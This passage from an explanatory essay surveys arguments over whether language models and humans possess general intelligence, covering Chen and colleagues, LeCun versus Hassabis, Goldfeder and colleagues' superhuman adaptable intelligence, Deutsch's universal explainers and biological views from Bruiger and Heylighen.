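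Much of the commentary answers objections by comparing language models with humans. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good a player as one who reached the same level in one year. The chess comparison answers the objection only if intelligence means what someone can do now. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, so by his definition the faster learner would be more intelligent.

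Models also do little until someone asks them to. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as giving accurate answers only when people consult it, and conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. This fits the idea of a discretionary goal, which someone else supplies. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner objects that they dismiss a plausible requirement too quickly. On the view he describes, a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations.

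The central step in the argument is to infer understanding from behaviour. People judge one another's understanding from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside one another's heads, and Chen and colleagues think the same evidence should count for machines.

Chen and colleagues assume from the outset that humans have general intelligence. They say the view that nobody has it is coherent and interesting, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Kenny Easwaran, another commenter on Daily Nous, singles out this assumption as the important step. Chen and colleagues say that Turing would have made the same assumption, but Easwaran is unconvinced. Turing had an exact idea of a universal computing machine, but it isn't clear that he would have applied universality to intelligence.

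Chen's summary, as quoted by Johnson, is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Someone who thinks humans are specialists could accept this and conclude that neither humans nor large language models (LLMs) have general intelligence.

### What the same behaviour proves

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, thinks a look-up table like Ned Block's shows that right answers alone don't prove intelligence, a conclusion Legg and Hutter would dispute. He also argues, without relying on the table, that the step from behaviour to intelligence is an *inference to the best explanation*, in which one accepts whatever best accounts for everything one knows. A shopper can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper learned that many people had been making convincing imitations. Similarly,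 Maudlin thinks it matters whether a good answer came from an unaided person or from a system that engineers built to produce such answers. Salvaggio makes a similar complaint, that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that the behaviour of language models can be explained without intelligence, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text and know that they work this way. He argues that human behaviour has no known explanation of this kind.

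This goes too far. Knowing that engineers trained the models to predict text doesn't explain how the models do it. To predict the last line of an unfamiliar proof, a system may have to work out the proof. Bergen, one of the authors Vannacci is answering, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. By that test, a complete explanation of the brain would show that people are not intelligent.

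**The critics' best reply is that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence of general intelligence in a model than in a person.** A person who passes a law exam can probably handle an unfamiliar legal question too, because human abilities tend to occur together. If a company has trained a model on thousands of similar exam questions, a pass shows less about what else the model can do. Chollet's point about chess programs also applies here.

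*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, gives some evidence for this reply. It cites medical tests on which models kept answering correctly when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. In another experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

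These findings concern models from 2025 or earlier, and better models may not share the weaknesses. But the reply doesn't depend on the findings. It requires evidence from problems unlike those in a system's training. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 are meant to provide such evidence, and a machine could meet the requirement.

### Which humans?

According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. The choice of humans alone can change whether a system meets the definition.

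Imagine a program that writes short English essays better than 60 percent of the adults who are fluent in written English. Suppose also that one adult in five worldwide is fluent, and that university graduates write better than the rest. The program's performance is the same in every row of this table:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Abilities that all normal humans develop | No result, because people don't learn to write without teaching |
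| All adults | Beats 92 percent |
| Adults fluent in written English | Beats 60 percent |
| Fluent university graduates | Beats perhaps 40 percent |
| The best living essayist | Loses |
| A magazine with editors, fact-checkers and a library | Loses |

The 92 percent consists of the four-fifths of adults who can't write English fluently, plus 60 percent of the remaining fifth. Morris and colleagues exclude people who lack the skill, because outperforming them is easy, and would rate the program Competent but not Expert. The program fails if it is compared with a typical graduate.

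Others set a higher standard. One reply to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) proposes peak human intelligence as a reasonable standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists a definition that requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". The magazine stands for a still higher standard, humanity with its tools and institutions. No one could run a space programme or a modern hospital alone, so anyone who cites these as products of human intelligence is describing what organised groups can do. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly rule out comparing an AI with everyone's combined knowledge.

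Fairness can also be a reason to set a higher bar. Another commenter on Leiter Reports notes that AI systems have more data, memory and computing power than any person. He suggests comparing them with a human who has similar resources, or limiting the machine to the energy and space a human needs. Otherwise, he says, the comparison is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. Burnell and colleagues face the same problem with tools. If a machine can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They would at least give the human participants the same tools. But an employer who wants to know whether a person or a machine does the job better might reasonably let each use its usual resources.

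Even a modest-sounding standard can be hard for a human to meet. On the DeepMind grid, a Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. But the median tax lawyer, the median Finnish translator and the median chess player are usually different people. If the list of tasks is long and varied enough, no individual matches the median skilled adult on most of them. Humans would then fail the test, even though they are the agreed example of the general intelligence it is meant to detect.

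The profiles of Burnell and colleagues have a milder version of this problem. One of their benchmarks is a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. The correlations behind the g factor make such people less rare. If scores follow a bell curve and each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A machine that passes this test is therefore more consistently able than most people.

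### Circularity and conventional yardsticks

If "general intelligence" means what humans can do, then humans have it by definition, and we learn nothing about them by saying so. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds a related problem in Chen and colleagues' argument. They define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, yet they call the requirement human-centred when critics say that some of those tasks need a body. Story says that a disembodied alien might well be intelligent but would not have general intelligence by their definition.

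Defenders of a human standard can reply that a standard may be conventional and still measure something. The metre was once defined as the length of a particular metal bar, and people could still use that bar to find out how tall a door was. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues chose the well-educated adult as their standard, then found by testing that GPT-5 could not store new memories.

Human ability is a less tidy standard than a metal bar for measuring length. People's abilities change with schooling and technology, so the standard needs a date as well as a population. Length is also a single quantity, whereas *Turing cycles*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities". It answers their question yes in one sense and no in another.

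Conventions can also suit one purpose and not another. Aguilera Briones drew on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of *explication*, replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that does a particular job. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on psychological tests or learning efficiency. Under the economic definition, it could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing workers. An employer and a psychologist could reasonably choose different definitions, as long as each says which one they are using.

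Still, no convention can establish that something as general as a human is general, just as measuring a door against the metre bar cannot establish whether a metre is long. Finding out how much of the full range of possible tasks people can handle would require a list of tasks that was not based on human abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues believe that such a list would show humans to be specialists.

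## The view that human intelligence is not general

People usually judge how general their intelligence is by the tasks they know about. The range seems endless, since someone can learn law, plumbing or the violin. Critics say this sample is biased because it rarely includes tasks that no human can do. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said that people are general in "all the things that we can apprehend". Yampolskiy (2020) quotes him in *Human ≠ AGI*, an early and detailed statement of the view that humans are specialists who cannot recognize the limits of their own abilities.

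### Tasks that no human can learn

Yampolskiy begins with a story in which a company announces an AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The makers explain that they have built a human-level AI, and that most people can't do those things either.

He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. To show that humans are not general, he needs only one task that a machine can learn and no human can. He offers several that narrow programs were already doing in 2020, such as estimating someone's face from their speech, extracting a password from the sound of typing, and predicting a person's age and smoking status from an image of the retina. He also suggests testing whether a task is beyond people by estimating how quickly an average person could learn it and checking whether 120 years, a very generous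 lifespan, would be enough.

LeCun uses a thought experiment for the same purpose. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, which is wired to treat neighbouring fibres as carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. In his example, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres in a fixed but random way. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. A learning program with no built-in assumptions about which points are neighbours would do equally well with or without the shuffle.

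Chollet gives an example in which only the goal changes. Shown a set of dots, people are good at finding a short route that visits them all. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot. He also says that people cannot handle four or more dimensions. That is true of human vision, but mathematicians have been proving theorems about four-dimensional spaces since the nineteenth century, so people may still be able to work out what they can't do by instinct.

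Yampolskiy's definition is also very demanding. If two agents could each learn a million skills, and each could learn one the other could not, neither would be general. He accepts that an AGI in his sense would already be superintelligent. His examples show that humans lack universal competence, but they don't settle whether "general" has a useful weaker meaning that humans satisfy.

### An argument about one word

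In December 2025 LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). His main example was chess, where a strong player has to search a branching tree of moves and replies. He said humans have neither the speed nor the memory to do this well.

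Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said a general system has an architecture that could, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He based this on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. A universal Turing machine can run any program with unlimited time and memory. Hassabis described both human brains and the large models behind today's AI as approximate Turing machines.

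On chess, Hassabis acknowledged that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best player ever, may not play perfectly, since he has finite memory and limited time. Hassabis found it more remarkable that humans had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun's point was about how well people perform existing tasks, and Hassabis answered by pointing to their ability to invent new ones.

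Chess is fairly weak evidence for Hassabis's view, because its inventors made it for human players. People would not have taken up a game that required multiplying 50-digit numbers at every turn. The 747 is better evidence, since the laws of aerodynamics do not depend on what people find easy.

The two men disagree less than they seem to. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in all domains. "So it's the word general that I just don't agree with," he says. He thinks no system could ever be completely general, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem, and he prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" because it makes no assumptions about humans.

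*General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a blog post replying to LeCun, objects that he reaches his conclusion by judging human intelligence against all possible problems. By that standard, nothing could be general. The post uses "general" to mean able to become competent in new domains through learning, which people plainly are to some extent.

### Why chess was easier than stairs

LeCun also appeals to *Moravec's paradox*, named after the computer scientist Hans Moravec. In the late 1980s, Moravec and others noticed that computers could do well on intelligence tests but failed at tasks that seem far easier. LeCun said on the podcast that computers have been doing calculus for decades, but that robots still can't do what any cat can.

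Moravec later described a "landscape of human competence", in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He thought humans were strong in areas that had long mattered for survival and weak in others. In his landscape, arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. He compared improving computers to rising water, which had already covered the lowlands and reached the foothills when he wrote.

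Some of this pattern has lasted. In March 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* asked researchers behind two leading humanoid robots, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Agility's Digit, whether their robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. One answered "Not reliably," and the other did not think the problem was totally solved. Yet Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) describes humanoids that can run, dance and do backflips.

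The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox as a general rule. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he thinks it reflects the values of AI technologists more than the facts. In his own article of the same name, on the site AI as Normal Technology, he calls the evolutionary explanation "highly dubious" and complains that AI researchers often make claims about the brain without training in neuroscience or evolutionary biology.

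There is a risk of cherry-picking examples, since some tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as adding two and two, and others are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. LeCun doesn't need a general rule, though, because chess and stairs are enough to show that a task can feel hard to people without being hard for a machine, and the reverse. But a list of tasks that are hard for robots does not establish the evolutionary explanation, which he would also need to show that evolution made humans specialists.

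### The case for dropping "general"

LeCun develops the argument with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in the February 2026 paper that sorts definitions of AGI by doing and learning. They reject two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an average educated person has many widely useful abilities, such as planning, walking, fine hand movements and abstract thought. The other is that people can specialise in any task, from medicine to plumbing. They consider both reasons circular because each takes its idea of generality from humans.

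They dispute the claim about existing abilities by suggesting that we ask an average person to play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. But failing at these tasks shows a low level of skill, not a narrow range of abilities, since most people can learn the rules of chess and play badly.

Goldfeder and colleagues respond to the claim about adaptability by arguing that people adapt well only to tasks like those they evolved to address. Their example is Carlsen, who represents the most that human adaptation has achieved in chess. Ordinary computers now beat him easily, and Goldfeder and colleagues say it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that does so. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, not objectively. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun makes the same point with a $30 gadget that can beat its buyer at chess.

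Calling Carlsen "objectively" bad at chess is too strong, because the standard is how he compares with other players, in this case computers. By that standard, today's best programs would also be bad at chess if a future program beat them as easily as they beat Carlsen. Perfect play would be an absolute standard, but nobody knows what it looks like.

The claim that people can't go far beyond evolved tasks also has counterexamples. Yampolskiy notes that people have memorised 100,000 digits of π using special techniques, an ability that can't have had any value to our ancestors. A cheap memory chip does much better, so the evidence for human specialisation again concerns how well people can do a task, not whether they can do it at all.

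Goldfeder and colleagues then set three conditions for a useful definition of the field's goal. It must be feasible, meaning that the goal is at least possible in theory. It must be consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They think the main existing definitions all fail:

| Definition | Fault they find | Their reason |
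|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human cognition isn't general, and the target is too narrow |
| Hassabis: do nearly any cognitive task that humans can | Inconsistent | It centres on humans and leaves out physical tasks |
| Chollet: acquire new skills efficiently | Inconsistent | Chollet himself says humans are general only in a limited sense |
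| OpenAI: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Inconsistent and not assessable | It covers only some tasks, and the list keeps growing |
| Morris and colleagues: combine wide range with at least human-level performance | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot produce such a system |
| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | No finite system can do well in so many environments |

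The charge of inconsistency holds against Hendrycks and colleagues only if humans are not general, which is the point in dispute. Chollet does not contradict himself, because by "general" he always means general relative to some range of tasks, just as "tall" can mean tall for a seven-year-old.

The objection about feasibility is weak against Legg and Hutter because their formula only ranks agents, just as engineers rate engines against a perfect efficiency that no engine can reach. Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that Legg and Hutter themselves saw practical obstacles to turning the measure into a test.

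### What counts as important

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement goal, *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI). A system with SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. It would not need all these skills in advance. Machine Learning Times stresses that the system would take on one task at a time.

Goldfeder and colleagues favour this goal because they think specialists do better when resources are limited. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was designed and trained specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, succeeded at that job. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry would match it. Learning several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but unrelated tasks can interfere with each other. Some large models reduce this interference by sending each request to a specialised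 part of the network. The paper presents this as a success for specialisation, but a system with enough specialised parts could still handle a very wide range of tasks.

They propose to measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This avoids having to list every skill to check, but someone still has to choose which tasks to time. One system might learn any card game in a minute but never learn to fold a shirt, while another takes a day to learn either. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much weight each task gets. Speed also depends on what the system already knew, which Chollet's definition takes into account but the SAI metric, as they state it, does not.

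Restricting the goal to useful tasks excludes a potentially infinite number of pointless ones. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined "utility", but mention economic value and social agreement as possible tests. Both tests depend on people, and Goldfeder and colleagues make this connection explicit at one point when they write of tasks with "human utility".

The restriction therefore brings back a human standard, but one based on human interests rather than human-level ability. Nobody can work out the shapes of thousands of proteins in their head, but the task counts because people want to know them. This doesn't make SAI inconsistent, because its proposers don't call it general, but it means that SAI cannot settle how general humans are by a neutral standard. SAI also leaves out many discretionary goals. Someone may want a machine to lose at chess in as many moves as possible,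 but a system that could never learn to do this would still qualify as SAI if nobody else thought the goal worthwhile.

### Following any program by hand

Hassabis's reply assumes that brains are like Turing machines, which Goldfeder and colleagues call "far from an obvious fact". A brain on its own is finite, but a person with unlimited paper comes much closer to being a Turing machine. Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk who follows written rules, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Anyone who can do this patiently and without mistakes can carry out any program that a computer can run, and in that sense human ability is universal in principle.

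Running a program by hand can take an enormous amount of time. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, IBM said that its 1997 chess computer evaluated roughly 200 million positions per second. Suppose a person with a copy of the program could evaluate one position a minute by hand. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so reproducing one second of Deep Blue's search would take about 380 years without sleep. At three minutes a move, a typical pace in serious chess, choosing one move would take about 68,000 years, far over the 120-year limit in Yampolskiy's test.

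Kasparov examined only a tiny fraction as many positions as Deep Blue and lost the match by just one point, so he turned search into good moves far more efficiently. The result supports LeCun's view if only winning counts, but not if intelligence includes making good use of limited resources.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer Hassabis mainly by appealing to such limits. They deny that they have confused general with universal intelligence, and say humans have neither, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, ten on-off inputs can form 1,024 patterns, and there are 2^1,024 rules for sorting those patterns into "yes" and "no", a number with 309 digits. A person could still write down any one of these rules as a list of 1,024 answers. With a million inputs, as in LeCun's nerve fibre example, most rules would need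 a list with far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

No computer could store such a list either. The count is a good argument against universal competence in any physical system, but it doesn't show that humans are more specialised than machines. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* makes a further distinction, writing that humans are "capable of learning anything not everything". Nobody has time to become a surgeon, a concert pianist and a fluent speaker of forty languages, but that doesn't show that any one of those skills is out of reach.

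A more serious weakness of the Turing-machine argument is that many machines can run any program if they have enough storage. A cheap programmable calculator could do so with unlimited storage, and nobody thinks the calculator has general intelligence. Hassabis makes the stronger claim that a brain could *learn* anything computable, which would require it to find the instructions itself rather than just follow ones that someone has supplied.

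LeCun's example of the shuffled eye shows that a task can be beyond one part of the mind but within reach of a person who reasons about it with tools. If someone gave the patient a list showing where each fibre belonged, the patient could reconstruct the picture on paper. At one fibre per second, reconstructing a single glance would take eleven and a half days. Without the list, the patient would first have to discover the order, perhaps by recording which fibres tend to be active together. A persistent mathematician might manage this in principle, but according to LeCun the visual part of the brain never would.

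### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, defends human universality. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be explained. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he says that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them. He uses the word "thinking" only for processes that can do this, and expects a true AGI to think in fundamentally the same way.

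Deutsch told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch* that the case has two parts. The first concerns hardware. Brains can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and technology can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some truths are as far beyond human understanding as quantum mechanics is beyond that of apes. David Deutsch replies that any special hardware needed to grasp them could only be another computer, and an artificial device could do that computer's work for us.

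This makes creating goals central. A chess program improves by concentrating on moves that lead to a fixed goal. Deutsch says an AGI could learn to win at chess, but could also refuse to play, choose an interesting move over a winning one, or invent a new game. Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess fits this view well, since the inventors were not solving a problem someone had set them.

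Patel objects that people seem to differ greatly in what they can understand. He cites a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of Americans could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replies that all of them could learn quantum computing, except those with serious brain defects. He thinks the others lack knowledge, culture or motivation, which he compares to software. Patel adds that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggests, without giving evidence, that some unidentified feature of the twins might lead adults to treat them alike.

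Deutsch's own theory also implies that universal hardware guarantees little. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made the necessary changes to its neurons. If so, the right hardware doesn't distinguish people from apes. He also believes that our ancestors were able to think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas.

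*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, questions whether being able to carry out any computation means being able to understand it. One commenter says that as a small child he could have performed every operation in Boolean logic, the true-or-false reasoning behind computer circuits, with no idea why he was doing it. A clerk working through Deep Blue's program might find the best move without learning anything about chess. Another commenter argues that finite memory limits which ideas a person can hold in mind, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. Deutsch's answer is to add more memory. The commenters reply that it would then be the enlarged mind that understood the idea, and it might be unable to explain it to the person it used to be.

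The history of science cannot settle whether humans can understand every explanation, because it includes only explanations that people were able to find. This is LeCun's point about blind spots, and it means that Deutsch cannot prove universality by pointing to past success. But LeCun gives no example of an explanation that humans could never understand. His examples are tasks that people do slowly or badly, and people can explain why they do them badly.

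LeCun and his co-authors can fairly conclude that unaided humans have marked strengths and gaps, and that feeling general is poor evidence of being general. Hassabis and Deutsch can also fairly conclude that people can go far beyond the tasks their ancestors faced, and that with enough paper and time they could follow any program. This ability falls short of universal competence because many goals have deadlines. For example, a person could in principle work out Deep Blue's next move by hand, but it would take about 68,000 years longer than the player's clock allows.

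## The view that intelligence is always tied to survival

Dan Bruiger thinks that intelligence, as we know it from living things, always serves the creature that has it, so the idea of an intelligence that would serve any goal equally well may not make sense. His doubt is different from the dispute between LeCun and his critics, who argue about how many kinds of problem people can solve.

His target is universal competence. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, defines it as the "ideal of unconditional ability to achieve any discretionary goal" . Together with *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, where Bruiger makes the case most fully, the essay gives an argument in five steps:

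1. The concept of intelligence comes from organisms.
2. The goals of organisms are not arbitrary. Natural selection has left only creatures that are organised to keep themselves going, and their abilities serve that end.
3. Each species' intelligence fits its niche, the conditions in which it makes its living. A universal intelligence would need a universal niche, and it isn't clear what that could be.
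4. A machine flexible enough to handle any task unsupervised would have to judge for itself what matters. Things matter only to a system with something to lose, and such a system has goals of its own.
5. The ideal machine would accept any goal and have none of its own. It would need stakes and also lack them, so the idea "may prove to be a contradiction in terms".

### Systems that produce themselves

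Much of this view rests on *autopoiesis*, Greek for "self-production", a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. In a living cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals the reactions need. If either fails, the other soon does too. A car factory is *allopoietic*, meaning it produces something other than itself.

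Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains how goals could arise from self-production. A thirsty animal will travel far to find water, while a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. The animal dies if it stops taking in resources and getting rid of waste. Whatever helps this flow is good for the animal and whatever hinders it is bad, which Heylighen takes to be the origin of value. Even a cell membrane makes a primitive version of this distinction when it lets food in and keeps poisons out.

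Organisms have internal substitutes for natural selection that can reveal a mistake before it kills them. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these *vicarious selectors*. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Heylighen adds that in humans, beliefs, reasoning and social norms do the same for dangers further ahead.

Pamela Lyon based an approach to cognition on similar ideas in a 2006 article that Bruiger cites. Her *biogenic* approach starts from what any living thing has to do to stay alive, whereas an *anthropogenic* approach starts from human thought and looks for simpler versions of it elsewhere. Bruiger describes the biogenic approach as centred on how an organism continually assesses its situation and values each stimulus by the effect on its own well-being. A swimming bacterium does something like this when it senses that food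 is getting scarcer or poison stronger and changes direction until things improve. On the biogenic view, the bacterium is doing a simple version of what brains do, though someone who starts from human thought may see only chemistry.

### Flight without feathers

People got the idea of intelligence from organisms, but that doesn't mean it applies only to organisms. They also got the idea of flight from birds, and aeroplanes fly without flapping or feathers.

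Bruiger raises this case himself and answers that birds and aeroplanes have more in common than aerodynamics, because both serve a wish to move freely and get from one place to another. He calls these "creaturely motives", and an aeroplane has a use only because people have them. Similarly, he argues that a baseball pitcher and a pitching machine do "the same" thing only under a description that leaves out most of what the pitcher is doing.

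Bruiger is right that nobody would build an aeroplane without some such motive, but the motive can belong to the passengers. An aeroplane on autopilot can reach Lisbon without wanting to. If intelligence is like flight in this respect, a machine could supply the ability while people supply the goals, and that is all universal competence requires. To rule this out, Bruiger has to show that intelligence, unlike flight, fails in a system that has nothing at stake.

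### If every survivor is intelligent

Bruiger equates intelligence with the ability to survive. So he accepts that all living things are "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent", and that a reflex is as intelligent as reasoning if it serves the organism equally well.

Tying intelligence to survival makes comparison difficult, since an oak, a bacterium and a physicist all survive and so all count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter rejected a biological standard for much the same reason.

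Ranking organisms instead by the range of conditions they can survive would reward abilities that most people don't mean by intelligence. Tardigrades, animals up to about a millimetre long, can survive being dried out, frozen and exposed to open space, all of which would kill an unprotected human, but they do this mainly by shutting down. A better scale comes from Heylighen, who says that as organisms evolved, they came to distinguish more and more of the conditions that affect them and to choose suitable actions for each combination. Humans would do well on that scale, but it measures discrimination and choice, and one could use it to rate a machine that isn't alive.

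The point about niches is more convincing as a claim about evolution. Bruiger argues that in stable conditions natural selection favours automatic behaviour that suits one purpose, because general problem solving needs a lot of brain tissue, which takes a lot of energy to maintain, and benefits the organism less directly. Unstable conditions favour general ability. Humans evolved to cope with a wide range of conditions, and their technology keeps widening that range. No species has lived in every possible environment, so it would be very surprising if evolution had produced universal competence.

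However, engineers can build things for conditions that no ancestor met. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence adds up results from many particular environments, so it does not require a single universal environment, which Bruiger says would have to be free of all particulars.

### Goals that harm the people who have them

Bruiger holds that a true agent can have only one final goal, its own existence. But some people starve themselves to death for a political cause, and Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die within weeks. Heylighen can explain the salmon because he holds that evolution selects for reproduction as well as survival, but a hunger striker may neither survive nor reproduce.

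Bruiger replies that humans remain strongly motivated by their needs as living bodies. They seem able to adopt any goal, he says, because they can conceive of goals that seem independent of their biological goal or even contrary to it. He also distinguishes the conscious person from the organism and allows that the two may have different tasks.

This is a large concession, because if an evolved creature can have a conscious self with goals that work against its body, then being autopoietic doesn't determine what its goals are. Heylighen's account suggests how a creature's goals can diverge from what helps it survive. A sweet taste usually signals food, but an animal that follows it will sometimes eat a poisonous fruit. Natural selection removes creatures that make such mistakes systematically, but this takes generations and still allows individual exceptions. Humans can also choose goals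 by imagining possible futures, an ability Heylighen calls *autotely*. Survival can therefore explain why creatures have goals at all, and why so many concern food, safety and status, even if some do nothing for survival.

Bruiger is still right that people can't make themselves care about just anything. Hardly anyone could come to care about counting blades of grass, for example. But someone who found the task boring could still count them accurately for a wage, and universal competence requires only that a system can achieve the goals it is given, whether or not it cares about them.

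### Uses that no list contains

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, a computer scientist and two biologists, have argued that algorithms cannot achieve general intelligence. Their argument concerns *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an object allows a creature to do with it. A screwdriver, one of Kauffman's favourite examples, can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody can list all its uses, because they depend on what else is available and what the user wants, and nobody can deduce the next use from the ones already known. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman hold that an algorithm is confined to possibilities its designers defined in advance, whereas an organism pursuing its own ends can find uses that nobody defined beforehand.

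Proponents of this view are right that no list of an object's uses is complete, but a program doesn't have to work from a list. English has only 26 letters, yet a program that can write English can describe a use of a screwdriver that nobody entered into it. The difficult part is recognising which of the countless uses it could describe are worth trying.

Heylighen illustrates the scale of this problem with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. No mind could examine them all, so any intelligence needs a way to ignore nearly everything. Heylighen calls this the *frame problem*, a term from early AI research. He says that values solve it in organisms, since an animal notices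 what might feed it or hurt it and mostly ignores the rest.

This is the strongest reason to think that intelligence needs stakes, because it concerns the ability itself and not only the motive for using it. But Heylighen describes large language models as an exception, because they avoid the frame problem by learning from billions of human texts which continuations are plausible in a given context. The writers' needs shaped what they found worth writing about, so a model trained on their texts learns what people find relevant without having those needs itself.

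This borrowed sense of what is relevant may fail in situations unlike any that people have written about, but a goal also helps to determine relevance. For a machine whose task is to open a tin of paint, a thin piece of steel is relevant and the colour of the curtains is not, no matter who wants the paint.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Language models also look like a counterexample to the claim that a flexible system must have something to lose. They carry out many different assigned tasks but do nothing to maintain themselves. Heylighen points out that if the electricity failed, an AI system would stop. The data centre's staff and equipment keep the energy flowing, and this plays no part in the system's decisions. He calls such systems *allotelic*, meaning that any goals they form are subordinate to a goal given by a user.

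The biological reply is Bruiger's view that a tool only displays its makers' intelligence. Others make similar claims about agency, the capacity to act on one's own behalf. Soto and Sonnenschein's *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) traces the apparent agency of machines to the humans who made them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025) denies that current systems have genuine agency, partly because they work within objectives that people set in advance.

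This reply is plausible about purposes but much less plausible about skill. Deep Blue's programmers wanted it to beat Kasparov, but none of them could have beaten him themselves. Similarly, a teacher doesn't get the credit for every theorem a former pupil proves. Bruiger is less sure about systems that program or modify themselves. Language models are closer to those systems than to Deep Blue, because they get most of their abilities from training rather than from handwritten rules.

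Not all writers who start from biology agree with Bruiger on this. Heylighen accepts that language models have no stakes or goals of their own, but credits them with "remarkable intelligence". Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, also contrasts organisms that maintain themselves with machines that pursue assigned goals. But he thinks digital systems could develop a biological kind of agency without being highly intelligent. If he is right, anyone who claims that high intelligence requires agency needs a further argument.

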